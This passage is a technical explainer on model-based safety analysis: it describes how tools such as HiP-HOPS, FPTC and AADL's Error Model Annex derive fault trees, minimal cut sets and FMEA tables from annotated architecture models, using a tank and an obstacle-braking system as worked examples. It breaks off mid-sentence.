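# Generating failure mode and effects analyses automatically from architecture models

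## FMEA, fault trees and the reasons for automating them

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method in safety and reliability engineering for working out, part by part, how a system can fail and what happens when it does. Engineers record the results in a table, where each row gives one failure mode (a way a component can fail, such as a valve stuck closed) and its effects on the system. The aerospace, nuclear and car industries use FMEA alongside fault tree analysis, in which an engineer starts from a failure of the whole system and traces it back to the component failures that could cause it.

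For decades engineers produced FMEA tables and fault trees by hand. Since the 1990s researchers and tool makers have written programs that derive them from a model of the system's design. It is uncertain whether descriptions of failure devised for valves and wires can also cover a component trained on data, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians. It is also uncertain whether the programs analyse combinations of several failures adequately or only produce long lists that look complete.

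### What an FMEA row contains

The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) set out definitions that are still in use. They distinguish a failure's local effect on the item itself, its effect on the next level up, and its end effect on the whole system. They also cover the failure's cause, how an operator or maintenance crew would discover it, and its severity, which the analyst judges by the worst consequence that could ultimately follow. A single failure point is a failure that would bring down the system and has no redundancy or alternative procedure to compensate for it. Criticality analysis is a second step that ranks failure modes by severity and probability together, and the name FMECA covers both steps. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2024)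 keeps most of these definitions with small changes.

A car headlight circuit is simple enough to work by hand. Price, Snooke and colleagues (1997), in *Combining functional and structural reasoning for safety analysis of electrical designs*, used one with separate switches for dipped and main beam. Wire 1 carries the current out of the dipped-beam switch. Suppose it breaks. No current leaves the switch, so the dipped lamps stay dark when the driver turns them on. The main beam has its own switch and still works. The row then looks like this, with a cause and scores invented for the illustration:

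| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Wire 1, output of the dipped-beam switch |
| Failure mode | Open circuit |
| Possible cause | Chafed wire |
| Local effect | No current leaves the switch |
| Next-level effect | Dipped lamps stay dark |
| End effect | No lights when the driver selects dipped beam; main beam unaffected |
| Severity, occurrence, detection | 8, 2, 3 |
| Risk priority number | 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 |

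Car makers score severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, so a failure that is hard to notice gets a high detection score. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, which is a crude way to rank failures. A nuisance with severity 2, occurrence 8 and detection 3 gets 48, the same as a serious failure with severity 8, occurrence 2 and detection 3, which is one reason to read the severity column by itself.

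### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree is a logical diagram of the causes of one system failure, called the top event. Gates connect the top event to basic events, which are causes that the analyst does not break down further. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, while the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do.

Lisagor (2010), in *Failure Logic Modelling*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, illustrates this with a tank that York uses for teaching. A controller keeps hazardous fluid at the right level by opening and closing a valve on the inflow pipe. Two sensors measure the level, and a "full" reading from either one makes the controller close the valve. The controller can detect an open or short circuit in a sensor. If one sensor fails in this way, it raises an alarm and ignores that sensor's readings. If both do, it shuts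 off the inflow. Cut down to three basic events, the tree for a loss of inflow is:

```
No fluid flows into the tank
└── OR
    ├── V: valve stuck closed
    └── AND
        ├── A: sensor A fails open
        └── B: sensor B fails open
```

In logical notation, $T = V \lor (A \land B)$. Replacing each gate with its inputs, from the top down, gives the sets of events that cause T. An OR gate puts its inputs into separate sets, while an AND gate puts them into the same set, so the result is {V} and {A, B}. Both are minimal cut sets, because each is enough to cause the top event but would not be if any event were removed from it. The set {V, A} also stops the inflow, but it is not minimal because V is enough alone. The order of a minimal cut set is the number of events in it, so {V} has order one and {A, B} has order two.

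The same sets give a probability. If the three events are independent,

$$P(T) = p_V + p_A p_B - p_V p_A p_B.$$

With a probability of 0.001 for each event, the total is about 0.001001, and nearly all of it comes from the valve.

Lisagor's full list for a tank that cannot supply fluid has ten minimal cut sets, six of order one and four of order two. A sensor that wrongly reads high is among the six, because a "full" reading from either sensor closes the valve, a rule that protects the tank against overflow but makes the supply more vulnerable to sensor faults.

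### Reasoning forward and backward

FMEA works forward from a component failure to its effects and is usually called inductive, while fault tree analysis works backward from a system failure to its causes and is called deductive. In *Engineering Failure Analysis & Design Optimisation with HiP-HOPS*, Papadopoulos, Walker and colleagues count this among the most fundamental differences between the two techniques.

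In the tank example, if sensor A fails open, the controller raises the alarm and continues with sensor B, so the fluid keeps flowing. The FMEA row for sensor B describes an equally harmless failure. Together the two failures cut off the supply, but a table of single failures doesn't include the pair. Adding every pair by hand is impractical. Price (1997) counted 214 single failures in the exterior lighting of a typical car, which makes 22,791 pairs, including impossible ones.

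An analyst working backward finds the pair as soon as they ask why the controller would close the valve. But a fault tree covers only its chosen top event, so an engineer who drew one for overflow alone would learn nothing about loss of supply. Lisagor therefore treats the two directions as complementary. Forward analysis can find dangerous system failures or check an existing list of them, while backward analysis can find causes that involve many apparently independent failures.

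### Architecture models and a changing design

An architecture model is a machine-readable description of a system's components and the connections between them. For the tank, it would list the tank, valve, controller and two sensors, and record that the sensors feed the controller and the controller commands the valve. Designers already create such models for their own work, but the models usually contain no information about failure.

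Without automation, safety engineers copy what they need out of the model by hand. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) points out that the resulting assessment holds only for the version of the design it came from. Even a small change can invalidate it. Suppose the tank's designers decide that the controller should close the valve only when both working sensors read "full". One sensor wrongly reading high no longer stops the supply, but one wrongly reading low can now let the tank overflow. The drawing of components and connections stays the same, but two fault trees and the FMEA rows for both sensors are now wrong.

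As early as 1980, the Department of Defense told contractors to update the FMECA as the design changed. It conceded that the greatest criticism of FMECA was "its limited use in improving designs", chiefly because it came too late and in isolation from the design work. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center still has to ask for the analysis to be a "living" document. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, it is not uncommon for a project to carry out FMEA and fault tree analysis only once or twice in a system's life because the manual work is so laborious.

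Another weakness of hand-made tables is inconsistent wording. Price notes that an engineer may describe one effect in two different ways, or use the same words for two slightly different effects. Nobody can then reliably find all the failures that lead to a given symptom.

However, Lisagor argues that building a fault tree by hand makes the analyst re-examine the system from a different angle than the designer's, which can expose dependencies the designer overlooked. Analysts lose this benefit when a program generates the tree.

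### From military procedures to programs

The US military first specified FMECA in November 1949, in a procedure numbered MIL-P-1629. The 1980 revision of its successor expressly excludes software. Bell Telephone Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1961 for the Minuteman missile programme, Boeing extended it, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission codified it in 1981. Lisagor considers fault tree analysis the larger step because it came with rules for building a model and methods for analysing it, whereas most descriptions of FMECA dealt with managing and documenting the work.

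Early FMEA programs did the clerical work and left the engineer to work out the effects. FLAME, which Price and colleagues developed over five years at the University of Wales, Aberystwyth, worked out the effects too. It imported a circuit from the designers' drawing tool and reduced each part to a resistance of zero, load or infinity. A path-finding algorithm then determined which parts of the circuit were active. The engineer added labels that linked the circuit to its purpose, for instance by defining the "dipped beam" function as present when the dipped lamps are active.

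FLAME simulated the healthy circuit through a series of switch operations and recorded which functions occurred. It then repeated the series once for every failure mode of every component and listed the differences. When wire 1 had infinite resistance, closing the dipped-beam switch produced "no lights" instead of the healthy circuit's "dipped beam". That difference is the end effect in the row above, and FLAME used the same words for it every time it occurred.

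AutoSteve, a rewritten version of FLAME, was in regular use at several car makers by 1997. Price reports that it ran the 214 lighting failures, spread over 90 components, in about a minute, and that an engineer could finish the report within a day instead of the several weeks needed by hand. The figure for manual work is a developer's estimate, not a trial result, but automation would still be faster even if that estimate were much too high. The simulator could also run combinations of failures above a chosen likelihood.

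Resistances work well for modelling lamps and relays but are little help with a hydraulic pump or a piece of software. Even in the headlight circuit, the engineer had to describe the electronic control unit separately. In the same decade, researchers at York developed a more general approach, the Failure Propagation and Transformation Notation (FPTN), which describes how failures enter, arise in and leave each component. HiP-HOPS, short for Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies, came out of the same York project and automatically generates fault trees and FMEA tables from such descriptions. In France, the University of Bordeaux and industrial partners developed AltaRica, a formal language for modelling components with states and events.

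### Two families of tools

Most of these tools either compose written failure logic or inject faults into a behavioural model. In HiP-HOPS, which composes failure logic, an engineer writes that the tank's valve delivers no fluid if it is stuck closed, receives no fluid, or gets no command to open from the controller. The program then combines this statement with those for the neighbouring components. For fault injection, the engineer needs a nominal model, which computes the flow from the valve's position when nothing has failed. Switching on a fault holds the position at "closed", and the program computes the effects. Papadopoulos and colleagues divide the field this way, as does a Chinese survey, *Review for model-based safety analysis of complex safety-critical system* (2017).

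Lisagor uses two criteria: where the model comes from, and what passes between its components. They yield three main approaches.

| Approach | Origin of the model | What passes between components | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure logic modelling | Built for the safety analysis | Deviations, such as missing or unwanted flow | FPTN, HiP-HOPS |
| Failure effects modelling | Built for the safety analysis | Simplified normal flows, such as pressure present or absent | Some AltaRica models |
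| Failure injection | Taken from the designers and extended | Normal flows | Tools from the European ESACS and ISAAC projects |

The remaining combinations are hybrids, which are common. HiP-HOPS becomes a hybrid when engineers attach its descriptions to a design model in Simulink, a widely used simulation tool.

Failure injection keeps the safety analysis consistent with the design by construction, and it can reveal that a design is dangerous even when nothing has failed. According to Lisagor, however, sufficiently detailed models arrive late, when changes are expensive, and a fault can spread only along flows the designers thought to include. A short circuit or a hydraulic leak may act against the direction of those flows. Failure logic can be written from an early sketch, but Lisagor knew of no technique that could formally verify it against the behaviour in the design model. HiP-HOPS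 in its original form also has trouble with leaks and short circuits, because it ties deviations to the flows in the design.

*Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment*, a later review by Sun, Gautham and colleagues (2022), supports most of this scheme. It also separates models that express faults through normal behaviour from models that contain only abnormal behaviour, with a mixed class between them. It finds three patterns for the model's origin: engineers inject faults into the design model, extend it with failure descriptions, or build a separate safety model by hand while referring to the design's structure. Each successive pattern gives engineers more freedom to describe complicated failures but makes the model less consistent with the design. The agreement is not fully independent, since Sun and colleagues present their patterns as an extension of the earlier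 criterion of origin.

The schemes classify AltaRica differently. Papadopoulos and colleagues group it with tools that simulate injected faults, while Sun and colleagues put it with FPTN among the separately built models. According to Lisagor's survey, they differ because researchers have written AltaRica models that pass only deviations, others that pass normal flows, and some that mix the two. The language allows all three, so each model has to be classified by what it passes.

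In both families, people still supply the failure modes. With HiP-HOPS, an engineer must enter the failure data for each component, and fault injection covers only the faults someone chose to inject.

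## How a component's failures are written down

An engineer enters each component's failure data as failure annotations. A failure annotation describes how the component's outputs go wrong, given its own failure modes and whatever goes wrong at its inputs. It does not describe the component's normal behavior.

### Deviations and logical expressions

Annotations describe deviations, which are departures from intended behaviour at an input or output. In HiP-HOPS a deviation has a two-part name. The first part is its class, meaning the kind of departure, and the second is the port (the input or output) where it occurs. `Omission-power` is therefore a missing supply at the port called "power". For every output deviation the engineer writes one expression:

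$$\text{output deviation} = f(\text{input deviations},\ \text{internal failure modes})$$

Here $f$ is a logical formula, usually built from AND and OR, whose variables are either true or false. If the formula uses only AND and OR, an additional failure can cause more deviations but cannot cancel one.

Walker, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Semi-Automatic FMEA supporting complex systems with combinations and sequences of failures*, annotate a pump. The line for missing outflow is:

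```
Omission-outflow = Omission-power OR mechanical_failure OR blockage OR Omission-inflow
```

Two of the causes come from outside the pump, and two arise within it and so have no port. Walker and colleagues' internal failure modes include electromagnetic interference, temperature and human error in controlling the component, as well as broken parts.

*Safety Analysis Concept and Methodology for EDDI development* (2021), a document from the European robotics research project SESAME, describes a valve with several output deviations. Fluid enters the valve at port a and leaves at port b, and a third port receives the control signal.

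| Output deviation | Meaning | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| `Omission-b` | Fluid should leave the valve but does not | `blocked OR stuckClosed OR Omission-a OR Low-control` |
| `Commission-b` | Fluid leaves the valve when it should not | `stuckOpen OR Commission-a OR Hi-control` |
| `Low-b` | Too little fluid leaves the valve | `partiallyBlocked OR Low-a` |

The engineer can also give each failure mode a failure rate. In SESAME's example, the valve sticks open ten times as often as it sticks closed. The expressions refer only to the valve's own ports, so the engineer can store them in a library and reuse them for every valve of the same kind.

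A deviation can occur even when the component meets its specification. Lisagor gives the example of a hydraulic valve that a controller wrongly commands to close. The valve does what its specification requires, but the system still lacks the pressure it needs. The table therefore lists `Low-control`, a control signal that is low when it should be high, as well as `blocked`.

The failure classes derive from HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which a team examines every flow in a plant using guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". These words covered timing and sequence poorly, and both matter for software. Pumfrey's software variant, SHARD, therefore uses six classes: omission, commission, too high, too low, too early and too late. According to Lisagor, these six are the basis of all the failure logic methods. Papadopoulos and colleagues reduce them to omissions, commissions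 and malfunctions, but HiP-HOPS accepts any set of classes as long as engineers use it consistently across components.

### Propagation, transformation and masking

A component can propagate a deviation at its input unchanged, as the valve does when too little fluid at `a` causes too little at `b`, or transform it into another class. The usual example of transformation is a fail-silent unit, which sends nothing when it detects that its input is wrong. Papadopoulos and colleagues write this as `O-out = V-in OR C-in`, meaning that a wrong value or an unwanted input causes an omission at the output.

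The third possibility is masking, where the deviation has no effect on the output. SESAME describes a controller with three inputs that falls silent only when at least two of them are wrong:

```
Omission-out = (Value-in1 AND Value-in2) OR (Value-in2 AND Value-in3)
               OR (Value-in1 AND Value-in3)
```

One wrong value satisfies none of the brackets, so the controller masks it. But the expression holds only if the controller can recognise wrong values. If two sensors drift by the same amount, they may outvote the healthy one, and the controller sends a wrong value instead of nothing. An engineer who expects this has to write a separate line for `Value-out`.

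HiP-HOPS has no symbol for masking. An input deviation that appears in no expression has no effect, so a reader cannot tell whether it was left out deliberately or by oversight. None of the four lines in the published pump annotation contains `Low-inflow`, so an analysis treats a pump that receives too little fluid as delivering a normal flow. Walker and colleagues may have judged this case harmless, or may have omitted it to keep a textbook example short.

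### The obstacle-braking example

The worked example is a small driver-assistance system. A fusion unit commands the brake to engage if either a camera detector or an ultrasonic sensor reports an obstacle. Both sensors share one power supply. The fusion unit and the brake are powered separately from the sensors, and the example omits their power. The vehicle moves slowly enough for either sensor to detect an obstacle in time.

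Each component has one internal failure mode:

- P: the power supply delivers no power.
- D: the camera detector fails to report an obstacle although it has power.
- U: the ultrasonic sensor fails to report an obstacle although it has power.
- F: the fusion unit receives a report and sends no command.
- B: the brake receives a command and does not brake.

D covers everything from a cracked lens to a neural network that misses a pedestrian. With the same name for both ends of each connection, the annotations are:

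```
Power supply:       Omission-power      = P
Camera detector:    Omission-camera     = D OR Omission-power
Ultrasonic sensor:  Omission-ultrasonic = U OR Omission-power
Fusion unit:        Omission-command    = F OR (Omission-camera AND Omission-ultrasonic)
Brake:              Omission-braking    = B OR Omission-command
```

A sensor that loses power passes the failure on as a missing report. The fusion unit masks the failure if one report is missing, but passes it on if two are.

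These lines cover only missing braking. The fusion unit's logic is reversed for unwanted braking because one false report is enough to cause it, so `Commission-camera` and `Commission-ultrasonic` are joined with OR. The tank's two level sensors involve the same trade-off.

### Other notations for the same logic

FPTN, the York notation from which HiP-HOPS descends, uses nearly the same equations. An engineer draws each component as a box and names each deviation along with its class, as in `no_hi : Omission` for missing hydraulic input. Two more statements make the engineer's intentions explicit. GENERATED BY lists the internal failures behind an output deviation, and HANDLED BY names a mechanism that always stops an input deviation, such as a circuit breaker that trips on too much current. HANDLED BY requires an engineer who considers a deviation harmless to give a reason. It doesn't fit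 the fusion unit, which stops a missing report only while the other sensor works.

An FPTN model is also separate from the design model and can become inconsistent with it. The Failure Propagation and Transformation Calculus (FPTC) removed this weakness by having engineers attach its clauses directly to the architecture model, which was originally a model of real-time software. A clause has an input pattern on the left and a result on the right. In SESAME's examples, `omission → late` is a transformation and `early → *` is masking, since the asterisk stands for normal behaviour. An underscore stands for anything, including normal behaviour.

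An FPTC program represents failures as tokens that move through the model. It starts with a failure in one component and puts the matching token on that component's output. It then applies the next component's clause for that token, passes on the result, and continues until no new tokens appear. In the obstacle-braking system, P sends an omission to both sensors and each passes one on. The fusion unit receives the pair (omission, omission), and an omission reaches the brake. If the program starts with D alone, the fusion unit receives (omission, \*) and the omission goes no further. The same happens with U alone. An analyst has to start a run with both D and U to find that they stop the braking together.

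Component fault trees show the logic as a diagram. Each component has a small fault tree whose open ends are the component's ports, and joining the ports gives the failure logic of the system. Zeller (2019), in *Model-based Safety Analysis on Capella using Component Fault Trees (CFTs)*, applies them at Siemens to an aircraft wheel brake, for which total loss of braking must occur on fewer than 5 in 10 million flights. The engineer describes the architecture, draws a tree for each component, joins the trees under a top event and runs an ordinary fault tree analysis. Several trees can share a branch. In the obstacle-braking system, P would appear once with lines to both sensors, so the diagram would show that the sensors share a weakness.

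The fifth notation, the Error Model Annex (EMV2), belongs to the Architecture Analysis & Design Language (AADL), a standardised language for describing software together with the hardware it runs on. EMV2's term for a deviation class is "error type". Feiler, Hudak and colleagues (2016), in *Architecture Fault Modeling and Analysis with the Error Model Annex, Version 2*, explain how engineers declare which error types may enter and leave each port, and then label the component's role:

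- An error source produces the error itself.
- An error path turns an incoming error into an outgoing one of the same type or another.
- An error sink masks an incoming error.

In their example, which is similar to the camera detector, a sensor is a source of bad data when it fails and has a path from loss of power to missing data.

The fusion unit's rule looks like this in the five notations:

| Notation | One missing report has no effect | Two missing reports stop the command |
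|---|---|---|
| HiP-HOPS | Implied, because no expression contains one report alone | `Omission-camera AND Omission-ultrasonic` |
| FPTN | Implied in the same way | The same equation with FPTN's names |
| FPTC | `(omission, *) → *` and `(*, omission) → *` | `(omission, omission) → omission` |
| Component fault trees | Implied by the AND gate | AND gate between two input ports and the output port |
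| EMV2 | Error sink, valid only in some circumstances | Condition on both inputs in a state machine for the component's errors |

All five can state the rule. EMV2 goes further by letting engineers combine error types, such as a message that is both late and out of range, and rule out impossible combinations, such as a message that is both early and late. They can also declare that an error does *not* leave a port. If they declare no sources, paths or sinks for a component, the analysis assumes that the component produces every error listed at its outputs and passes every incoming error to every output. For the pump, whose low inflow was not mentioned, this default would err on the side of too many warnings, whereas HiP-HOPS gives none.

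The notations also treat connections differently. In FPTC and EMV2, a connection can cause an error, for example when the sender measures in Celsius and the receiver expects Fahrenheit. A HiP-HOPS connection can change how deviations spread but has no failure modes, so if a network cable might break, the engineer has to model it as a component.

EMV2 comes with a library of error types, for which Procter and Feiler (2018), in *The AADL Error Library*, give formal definitions. They regard a component's output as a series of messages $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, where message $s_i$ has the value $v_i$, the set of acceptable values is $V_i$, and $\varepsilon$ stands for a missing message. Three of the definitions are:

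$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{item omission:} &\quad \exists i:\ s_i = \varepsilon\\
\text{service omission:} &\quad \forall i:\ s_i = \varepsilon\\
\text{item value error:} &\quad \exists i:\ v_i \notin V_i
\end{aligned}
$$

An item omission means that at least one message is missing, and a service omission means that all of them are. A transient omission falls between the two and is a limited run of missing messages with normal ones before and after. The library also separates wrong values that the system can detect with the information it has from those that only an all-knowing observer would notice. A fail-silent unit falls silent in the first case but not the second, and a plain `V-in` could mean either.

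### Four assumptions behind the annotations

Whichever notation engineers choose, they rely on four assumptions. The first is that a finite list of deviation classes is enough. Procter and Feiler argue that although the causes of failure are practically endless, a component can affect its neighbours in only a limited number of ways at a chosen level of detail. This is convincing for a single message, because there are few ways it can fail other than being missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong.

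Failures that involve a series of messages are harder to describe. Procter and Feiler admit that their own library mistakenly omitted a type for unwanted messages that arrive more often than some limit. On a military aviation project, engineers found that location information travelled along two routes, one much slower than the other. The receivers could disagree even if each message was correct, so describing this failure requires a class that compares copies of a message.

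Suppose the camera detector finds an obstacle in every second image, and the fusion unit acts only after three reports in a row. The vehicle then never brakes, even though half the reports are right. The engineer can record this as an omission, but only by knowing the fusion unit's rule. The class "late" is similarly imprecise, because it covers both a harmless delay of a few milliseconds and one that ends in a collision. More classes would help, but every component would then need more expressions. Lisagor mentions a trial of larger sets of guide words, which concluded that the six general classes are likely to be more efficient.

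The second assumption is that both ends of a connection use the same classes with the same meaning. EMV2 tools check part of this automatically. Feiler and colleagues illustrate the check with a case they describe as representative of a real one. A navigation unit supplied airspeed to an aircraft's flight management system, which was prepared for missing data. In a vibration test, two circuit boards in the navigation unit touched and corrupted the airspeed. The engineer in charge added "corrupted data" to the unit's outgoing errors and did nothing else, assuming the safety assessment had already covered it. When the tool compared the two specifications, it reported that the flight management system did not handle corrupted data.

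The check compares names, so if independent teams give one error two names, somebody has to write a table of equivalents. In the guide by Feiler and colleagues, one example library defines `StuckClosed`, but another that builds on it mistakenly refers to `StuckShut`. A program can catch this because `StuckShut` doesn't exist. It is harder to catch two teams using one name for different things. For example, the camera team might use "omission" to mean that the detector sends no message, while the fusion team uses it to mean that no report of the obstacle arrives. If the detector keeps sending "road clear" in front of a pedestrian, that isn't an omission in the camera team's sense. Their annotation would list the failure as a wrong value, if at all, so the fusion unit's line for missing reports would never match it.

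A third assumption is that a component's failure logic holds wherever it is used. Walker and colleagues call the data "mostly context independent". Papadopoulos and colleagues derived their version of the valve for one simple function, staying closed unless the control signal is on, and expect changes mainly to the failure rates. But the logic can change too. According to SESAME's table, `stuckOpen` is enough by itself to let out unwanted fluid, which is true only if there is fluid at the inlet. In a system that turns off the pump whenever the valve should be closed, the annotation overstates the danger.

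The fusion unit's line can also err in the other direction. Car ultrasonic sensors reach only a few metres. That is enough at parking speed, but a vehicle on a fast road needs a longer distance to stop, so a missing camera report alone prevents it from braking in time. The correct expression for fast roads is `F OR Omission-camera`, and an engineer who takes the line with AND from a library would wrongly count the ultrasonic sensors as a backup.

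Some notations let engineers record part of the context. In HiP-HOPS, a component can carry a potential cause such as "Flood", which takes effect only after the engineer links it to an actual flood in the system. In EMV2, an engineer can add a condition such as "operating in autoland mode" to an error source, but only as a remark for human readers. Lisagor concluded that existing failure logic techniques needed changes to adequately handle systems that reconfigure themselves, and extended them with separate failure logic for different modes of operation.

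The last assumption, that failures spread only along the connections in the model, does not always hold. Feiler and colleagues describe two processors that sit close together with no cable between them. If one overheats, it can corrupt the other's memory. EMV2 lets the engineer add a path for heat by hand. It supplies some hidden paths itself, such as those from a processor to all the software running on it. It also treats the parts of a program as able to disturb one another if nothing protects their memory.

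The model of the obstacle-braking system shows the power supply as a shared weakness, but it doesn't show mud as one. A single splash can cover both the camera lens and the ultrasonic sensor, so that D and U occur together although the model contains no link between them. HiP-HOPS can record the splash as a common-cause failure and EMV2 can record it as an extra path, but an engineer has to think of it first. Lisagor traces this limitation to HAZOP and SHARD, which concentrate on the flows in the intended layout. To reduce it, a now-obsolete British defence standard had teams apply the guide words to the components and the architecture as well.

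## From annotations to fault trees and FMEA tables

Once the components are annotated, the engineer needs to give HiP-HOPS little more than a list of the system failures to investigate. HiP-HOPS builds a fault tree for each failure, reduces the trees to minimal cut sets and rearranges the cut sets into an FMEA table. *A Method and Tool Support for Model-based Semi-automated Failure Modes and Effects* (Papadopoulos, Parker and Grante, 2004) added the table to earlier work on generating fault trees. The paper calls the trees a "forest" because they can share branches.

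### Building the fault tree

The program works backward from the system's outputs towards its power supplies, sensors and operators. The core of the procedure, as SESAME sets it out, is short:

1. Take a system failure and find the output deviation that causes it.
2. Replace that deviation with the expression from the component's annotation.
3. For each input deviation in the expression, follow the connection back to the component at the other end and find the output deviation of the same class there.
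4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no input deviations are left.

In the obstacle-braking system, the failure to investigate is that the vehicle does not brake for an obstacle, so the search starts at `Omission-braking`:

```
Omission-braking
= B OR Omission-command
= B OR F OR (Omission-camera AND Omission-ultrasonic)
= B OR F OR ((D OR Omission-power) AND (U OR Omission-power))
= B OR F OR ((D OR P) AND (U OR P))
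```

The last line contains only basic events. The program also keeps the deviations it passed on the way, so an engineer can see the route by which a failure reaches the brake:

```
Omission-braking
└── OR
    ├── B
    └── Omission-command
        └── OR
            ├── F
            └── AND
                ├── Omission-camera
                │   └── OR
                │       ├── D
                │       └── Omission-power ── P
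                └── Omission-ultrasonic
                    └── OR
                        ├── U
                        └── Omission-power (same branch as above)
```

The search reaches `Omission-power` twice, once through each sensor. On the second visit, HiP-HOPS links to the branch it has already built instead of copying it. Papadopoulos, Grante and colleagues point out in *Continuous Assessment of Designs and Re-use in Model-Based Safety Analysis* (2005) that such links expose dependencies between channels that the designers believed to be independent.

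Every deviation in this example is an omission, but a component can turn one class of deviation into another. In SESAME's own example, a motor's controller sends nothing if its sensor supplies a wrong value. A search for the causes of a stopped motor therefore traces the controller's missing output back to a wrong sensor value, and then to a misaligned sensor.

Step 3 fails if the component at the other end has no deviation of the right class. For example, the pump in the previous section delivers too little when its power is low. If the engineer who annotated the power supply considered only a total loss of power, `Low-power` has no match there. SESAME lists such unmatched deviations among the defects that the program has to deal with before it can analyse a tree. If the program treats an unmatched deviation as something that never happens, the tree omits one cause of the pump's low flow.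 Under an AND gate the error would be greater, because the tree would omit the whole combination of causes.

Some connections have their own failure logic. When two outputs feed one input, an engineer can specify that an unwanted signal from either output reaches the input, but that the input receives no signal only if both outputs fail to send one. The program also follows the links between software and the hardware that runs it. If the camera detector's software runs on a separate processor, a failure of that processor becomes another cause of `Omission-camera`.

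### Subsystems and loops

Large models have components inside subsystems, and engineers can annotate both levels. HiP-HOPS joins the two with an OR gate. Suppose the camera detector and the ultrasonic sensor form a sensing subsystem, and an engineer notes at that level that electromagnetic interference, E, suppresses all its outputs. The part of the tree below the AND gate becomes

$$(E \lor D \lor P) \land (E \lor U \lor P),$$

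and E is now enough by itself to stop the braking. One line covers every component in the subsystem, which saves a lot of repetition. But because the gate is always an OR, a note at subsystem level can only add causes. If the subsystem as a whole has some protection against a failure of its parts, the engineer has to model the protection as a component.

A loop arises when a deviation is among its own causes. Suppose the brake answers each command with a reply, and the fusion unit sends no further command until the reply arrives. With R for a brake that fails to reply, and leaving out the sensors, the annotations are:

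```
Omission-command = F OR Omission-reply
Omission-reply   = R OR Omission-command
```

Substituting the second line into the first gives `F OR R OR Omission-command`, and the search could repeat forever. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, HiP-HOPS includes the loop's logic only once, which leaves `F OR R`. It also prints a warning so that the analyst can check whether the loop is real or a modelling error.

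Cutting the loop is reasonable for a running system, because a missing command must have some first cause. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that the final effect is normally clear "in the steady state". But at start-up, if the fusion unit waits for a reply before sending its first command and the brake waits for a command before sending its first reply, the vehicle never brakes even though no component has failed. No basic event represents this deadlock, so it cannot appear in any cut set, and the warning is the analyst's only hint of it.

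### Reducing the tree

To find the minimal cut sets, the program multiplies out the brackets and removes whatever is redundant. For the two sensors:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(D \lor P) \land (U \lor P) &= (D \land U) \lor (D \land P) \lor (P \land U) \lor (P \land P)\\
&= (D \land U) \lor (D \land P) \lor (P \land U) \lor P\\
&= P \lor (D \land U)
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line follows because P together with P is P, and the third leaves out the two pairs that are not minimal. With B and F added, the minimal cut sets for missing braking are {B}, {F}, {P} and {D, U}.

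The power supply is therefore a single point of failure, although no annotation states this. The two sensor lines each include a loss of power, and the fusion unit's line includes two missing reports, but an engineer could write and check all three without noticing what they imply together.

Walker and colleagues obtained a similar result for a simplified brake-by-wire system. Two electronic control units each calculate the braking command, and a comparator passes it on only if the two results match. Both units read a wheel's speed from the same sensor. If that sensor reads too high, a locked wheel can register as turning normally, so both units calculate the same wrong command and the wheel stays locked. The program reduces "sensor high AND sensor high" to a single event. The resulting causes of a locked wheel are a faulty actuator, a faulty data bus and a faulty sensor, any one of which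 is sufficient. Walker and colleagues add that a real system would have plausibility checks, but they assume that some sensor errors would still go undetected.

### From cut sets to a table

To turn causes into effects, the program goes through the cut sets and makes an entry for every event in each one. If the event is alone in its set, the system failure is a direct effect of that failure mode. If the set has other members, the system failure is a further effect, and the entry lists the other members as the failures that must accompany it. A cut set of order two thus produces two entries, one from each side. The complete result for the obstacle-braking system is:

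| Component | Failure mode | Direct effect | Further effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | P: delivers no power | No braking | None |
| Camera detector | D: fails to report an obstacle | None | No braking, together with U |
| Ultrasonic sensor | U: fails to report an obstacle | None | No braking, together with D |
| Fusion unit | F: sends no command | No braking | None |
| Brake | B: does not brake | No braking | None |

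HiP-HOPS presents direct and further effects in separate tables on linked web pages. An ordinary FMEA of single failures would stop at the third column, where the two sensor failures look harmless. Papadopoulos, Walker and colleagues, in *A Synthesis of Logic and Bio-inspired techniques*, suggest using the full table to determine how many simultaneous failures a system can tolerate. The system here cannot tolerate some failures even when they occur alone.

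"None" means only that the failure mode contributes to none of the system failures the engineer chose to investigate. The table also lacks two of the columns in the headlight example, the local effect and the effect at the next level up. That information is in the fault tree, but the conversion drops it. An engineer who wants it in the table can choose an output inside the system as an additional top event. If `Omission-camera` were a top event, D and P would both have the direct effect "no camera report".

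### What a row leaves out about a combination

Tables for several system failures are easier to misread. Walker and colleagues give a small abstract example with four component failures, A to D, and two system failures:

- System Failure 1 has the minimal cut sets {A} and {B, C}.
- System Failure 2 has the minimal cut sets {A}, {B} and {C, D}.

Their table, slightly rearranged, is:

| Failure | Together with | Effect |
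|---|---|---|
| A | None | System Failures 1 and 2 |
| B | None | System Failure 2 |
| B | C | System Failure 1 |
| C | B | System Failure 1 |
| C | D | System Failure 2 |
| D | C | System Failure 2 |

Failure A causes both system failures on its own. Walker and colleagues call it a common cause of the two, though it is a single component failure, not a common-cause failure in the usual sense.

The row for C with B lists only System Failure 1. But B alone causes System Failure 2, so B and C together result in both system failures. The table is still correct, because C contributes nothing to System Failure 2 when B is present, which means {B, C} is not a minimal cut set for that failure. Each row records a minimal contribution to one system failure, not everything that happens when the listed components fail.

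To find the full outcome of a combination $S$, an engineer has to collect every system failure that has a minimal cut set inside $S$:

$$\text{outcome}(S) = \{\, T : \text{some minimal cut set of } T \text{ is contained in } S \,\}$$

For {B, C} this gives both failures, one from {B, C} and one from {B}. The difference matters for severity. If System Failure 1 is a dead horn and System Failure 2 is a loss of power steering, someone who judged the combination by its row alone would rate it as a nuisance.

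It matters more if two system failures are worse together than separately, since no row shows them side by side. The remedy is to make their joint occurrence a top event. For the abstract example,

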